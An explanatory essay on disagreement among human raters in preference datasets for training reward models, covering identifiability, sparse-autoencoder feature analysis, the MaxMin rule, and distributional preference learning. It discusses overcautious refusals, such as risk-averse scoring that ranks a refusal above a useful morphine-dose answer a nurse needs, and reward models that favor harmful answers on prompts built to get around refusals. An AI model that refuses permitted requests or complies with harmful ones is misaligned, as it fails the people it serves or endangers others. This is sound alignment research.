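Many preference datasets don't record which choices came from the same person. If short answers win 90% of the time in such a dataset, 10% of raters may always want long ones, or all raters may prefer short answers and pick the long one by accident 10% of the time.

If 10% of choices favor the long answer, a lasting minority of 10% of people may always prefer long answers, or everyone may pick them by accident 10% of the time. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that no analysis of anonymous choices between two answers can tell these cases apart. In both, two different people disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Asking the same people twice does separate the cases, because a person's two choices never differ if there is a lasting minority, but differ 18% of the time if the long answers are accidents.

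Some raters may have no preference and pick an answer only because the form requires one. Letting them abstain would reveal this. Saravanan and colleagues checked their results only on artificial data.

Other kinds of feedback can also help. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for three-way comparisons. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that, under a particular model of how people make decisions, the time they take to choose can make it possible to estimate the average preference of a mixed, anonymous group.

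### Describing what the choices reward

After sorting the raters, the developer still has to work out what they want. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) start from the answers instead. They subtract the embedding of one answer in each pair from that of the other and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. A language model describes each of the 32 resulting features, such as "refuses user's request". The researchers then estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after adjusting for length.

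Refusals had opposite effects in two widely used datasets. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote on pairs of answers, refusing lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. A developer who combines the datasets trains one reward model on two groups of raters who disagree about safety.

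When a dataset records which choices came from the same person, the method can also find features on which raters differ. In one such dataset, most people preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. No one had labeled these people or suggested the preference in advance.

### When the worst-off group wants harmful answers

The main objection to the MaxMin rule is that there may be good reason to serve a group badly. Suppose 5% of raters always choose the answer that explains how to build a weapon. In ordinary training, the other raters outvote them. But if the sorting step puts them in their own group, a safe chat model will earn low scores from that group, and training under the MaxMin rule will push the model to please them.

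Some raters prefer unsafe or unfriendly answers. Movva and colleagues found that many of the refusals LMArena voters rejected were correct, and that the winning answer was often unsafe. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that users tend to praise a model for answering inappropriate requests. In the MaxMin experiments, one group wanted unfriendly answers, and the rule gave that group more of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be "quite dangerous".

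One response is to limit which preferences can influence training. Shirali and colleagues note that a widely accepted standard of safety may matter more than individual preferences. Movva and colleagues suggest adapting a model to each user only on low-risk features, such as whether it writes in paragraphs or lists, and not on politics.

Another option is to correct the harmful choices. Movva and colleagues reversed the votes on up to 1,000 LMArena pairs that showed the strongest signs that the voter had rejected a refusal. A reward model trained on the corrected data reached 46.2% accuracy on a safety test, up from 8.9%, with no clear loss on other abilities. Random guessing on the safety test gets 25%.

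Both replies require someone to decide which refusals were right. A group of raters who dislike refusals could include both people who asked for weapons and nurses who asked about doses, and reversing all their votes would teach the reward model to favor refusing the nurses. A developer can avoid much of this risk by using the groups only to decide what to investigate, and by having people read a sample of each group's choices before changing the training.

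### Detecting disagreement without naming groups

Siththaranjan and colleagues offer a way to measure disagreement without sorting anyone. Their method, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. If people disagree about an answer, its range should be wide. They summarize a whole dataset with

r² = variation between answers' average scores / (that variation + average variation within an answer's range).

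A low r² means that something missing from the data, such as who made each choice, affects the results.

The method was tested on HH-RLHF, where some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. For one version of the method, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness choices and 0.77 on the harmlessness choices, but only 0.53 on the two combined. This drop revealed the conflict without any data on which instructions each rater had followed. Careless choices can also widen the ranges, so a low r² doesn't prove that there are separate groups. The developer can read the answers with the widest ranges to see what people disagree about.

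The researchers also tried judging each answer by the value that only 1% of its possible scores fall below. On prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for the more successful version of this approach. Accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to harmless prompts fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

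That small average loss could still fall mostly on one group. Suppose a full answer about morphine doses has an average score of 6 with a standard deviation of 2, because some raters find it useful and others find it dangerous. A refusal averages 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The bottom of the range is about 1.3 for the full answer and 3.8 for the refusal, so the refusal ranks higher, although raters on average prefer the full answer. Nurses would lose out because other people disagree about the answers nurses need.

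### People who never rate

None of these methods can find a group that has no members among the raters. If low-income students never use the admissions chatbot, no customer's choice will show that they need to hear about the Pell Grant. The MaxMin rule would protect the worst-off group among the paying customers and still leave these students out.

Feedback from ordinary users covers more people but may reveal little about refusals. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* examines two collections of conversations. Models refused in about 2.5% of responses in one and under 1% in the other, and refusals were about as common whether or not the user complained.

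Even raters from the right group can choose only between the answers they are shown. Movva and colleagues point out that a dataset can't measure a preference if the two answers in a pair never differ in that respect. If both answers about morphine are vague, a nurse's choice can't show that the nurse would have wanted the dose. A developer who recruits hospice nurses as raters therefore also has to show them pairs in which only one answer gives the dose.
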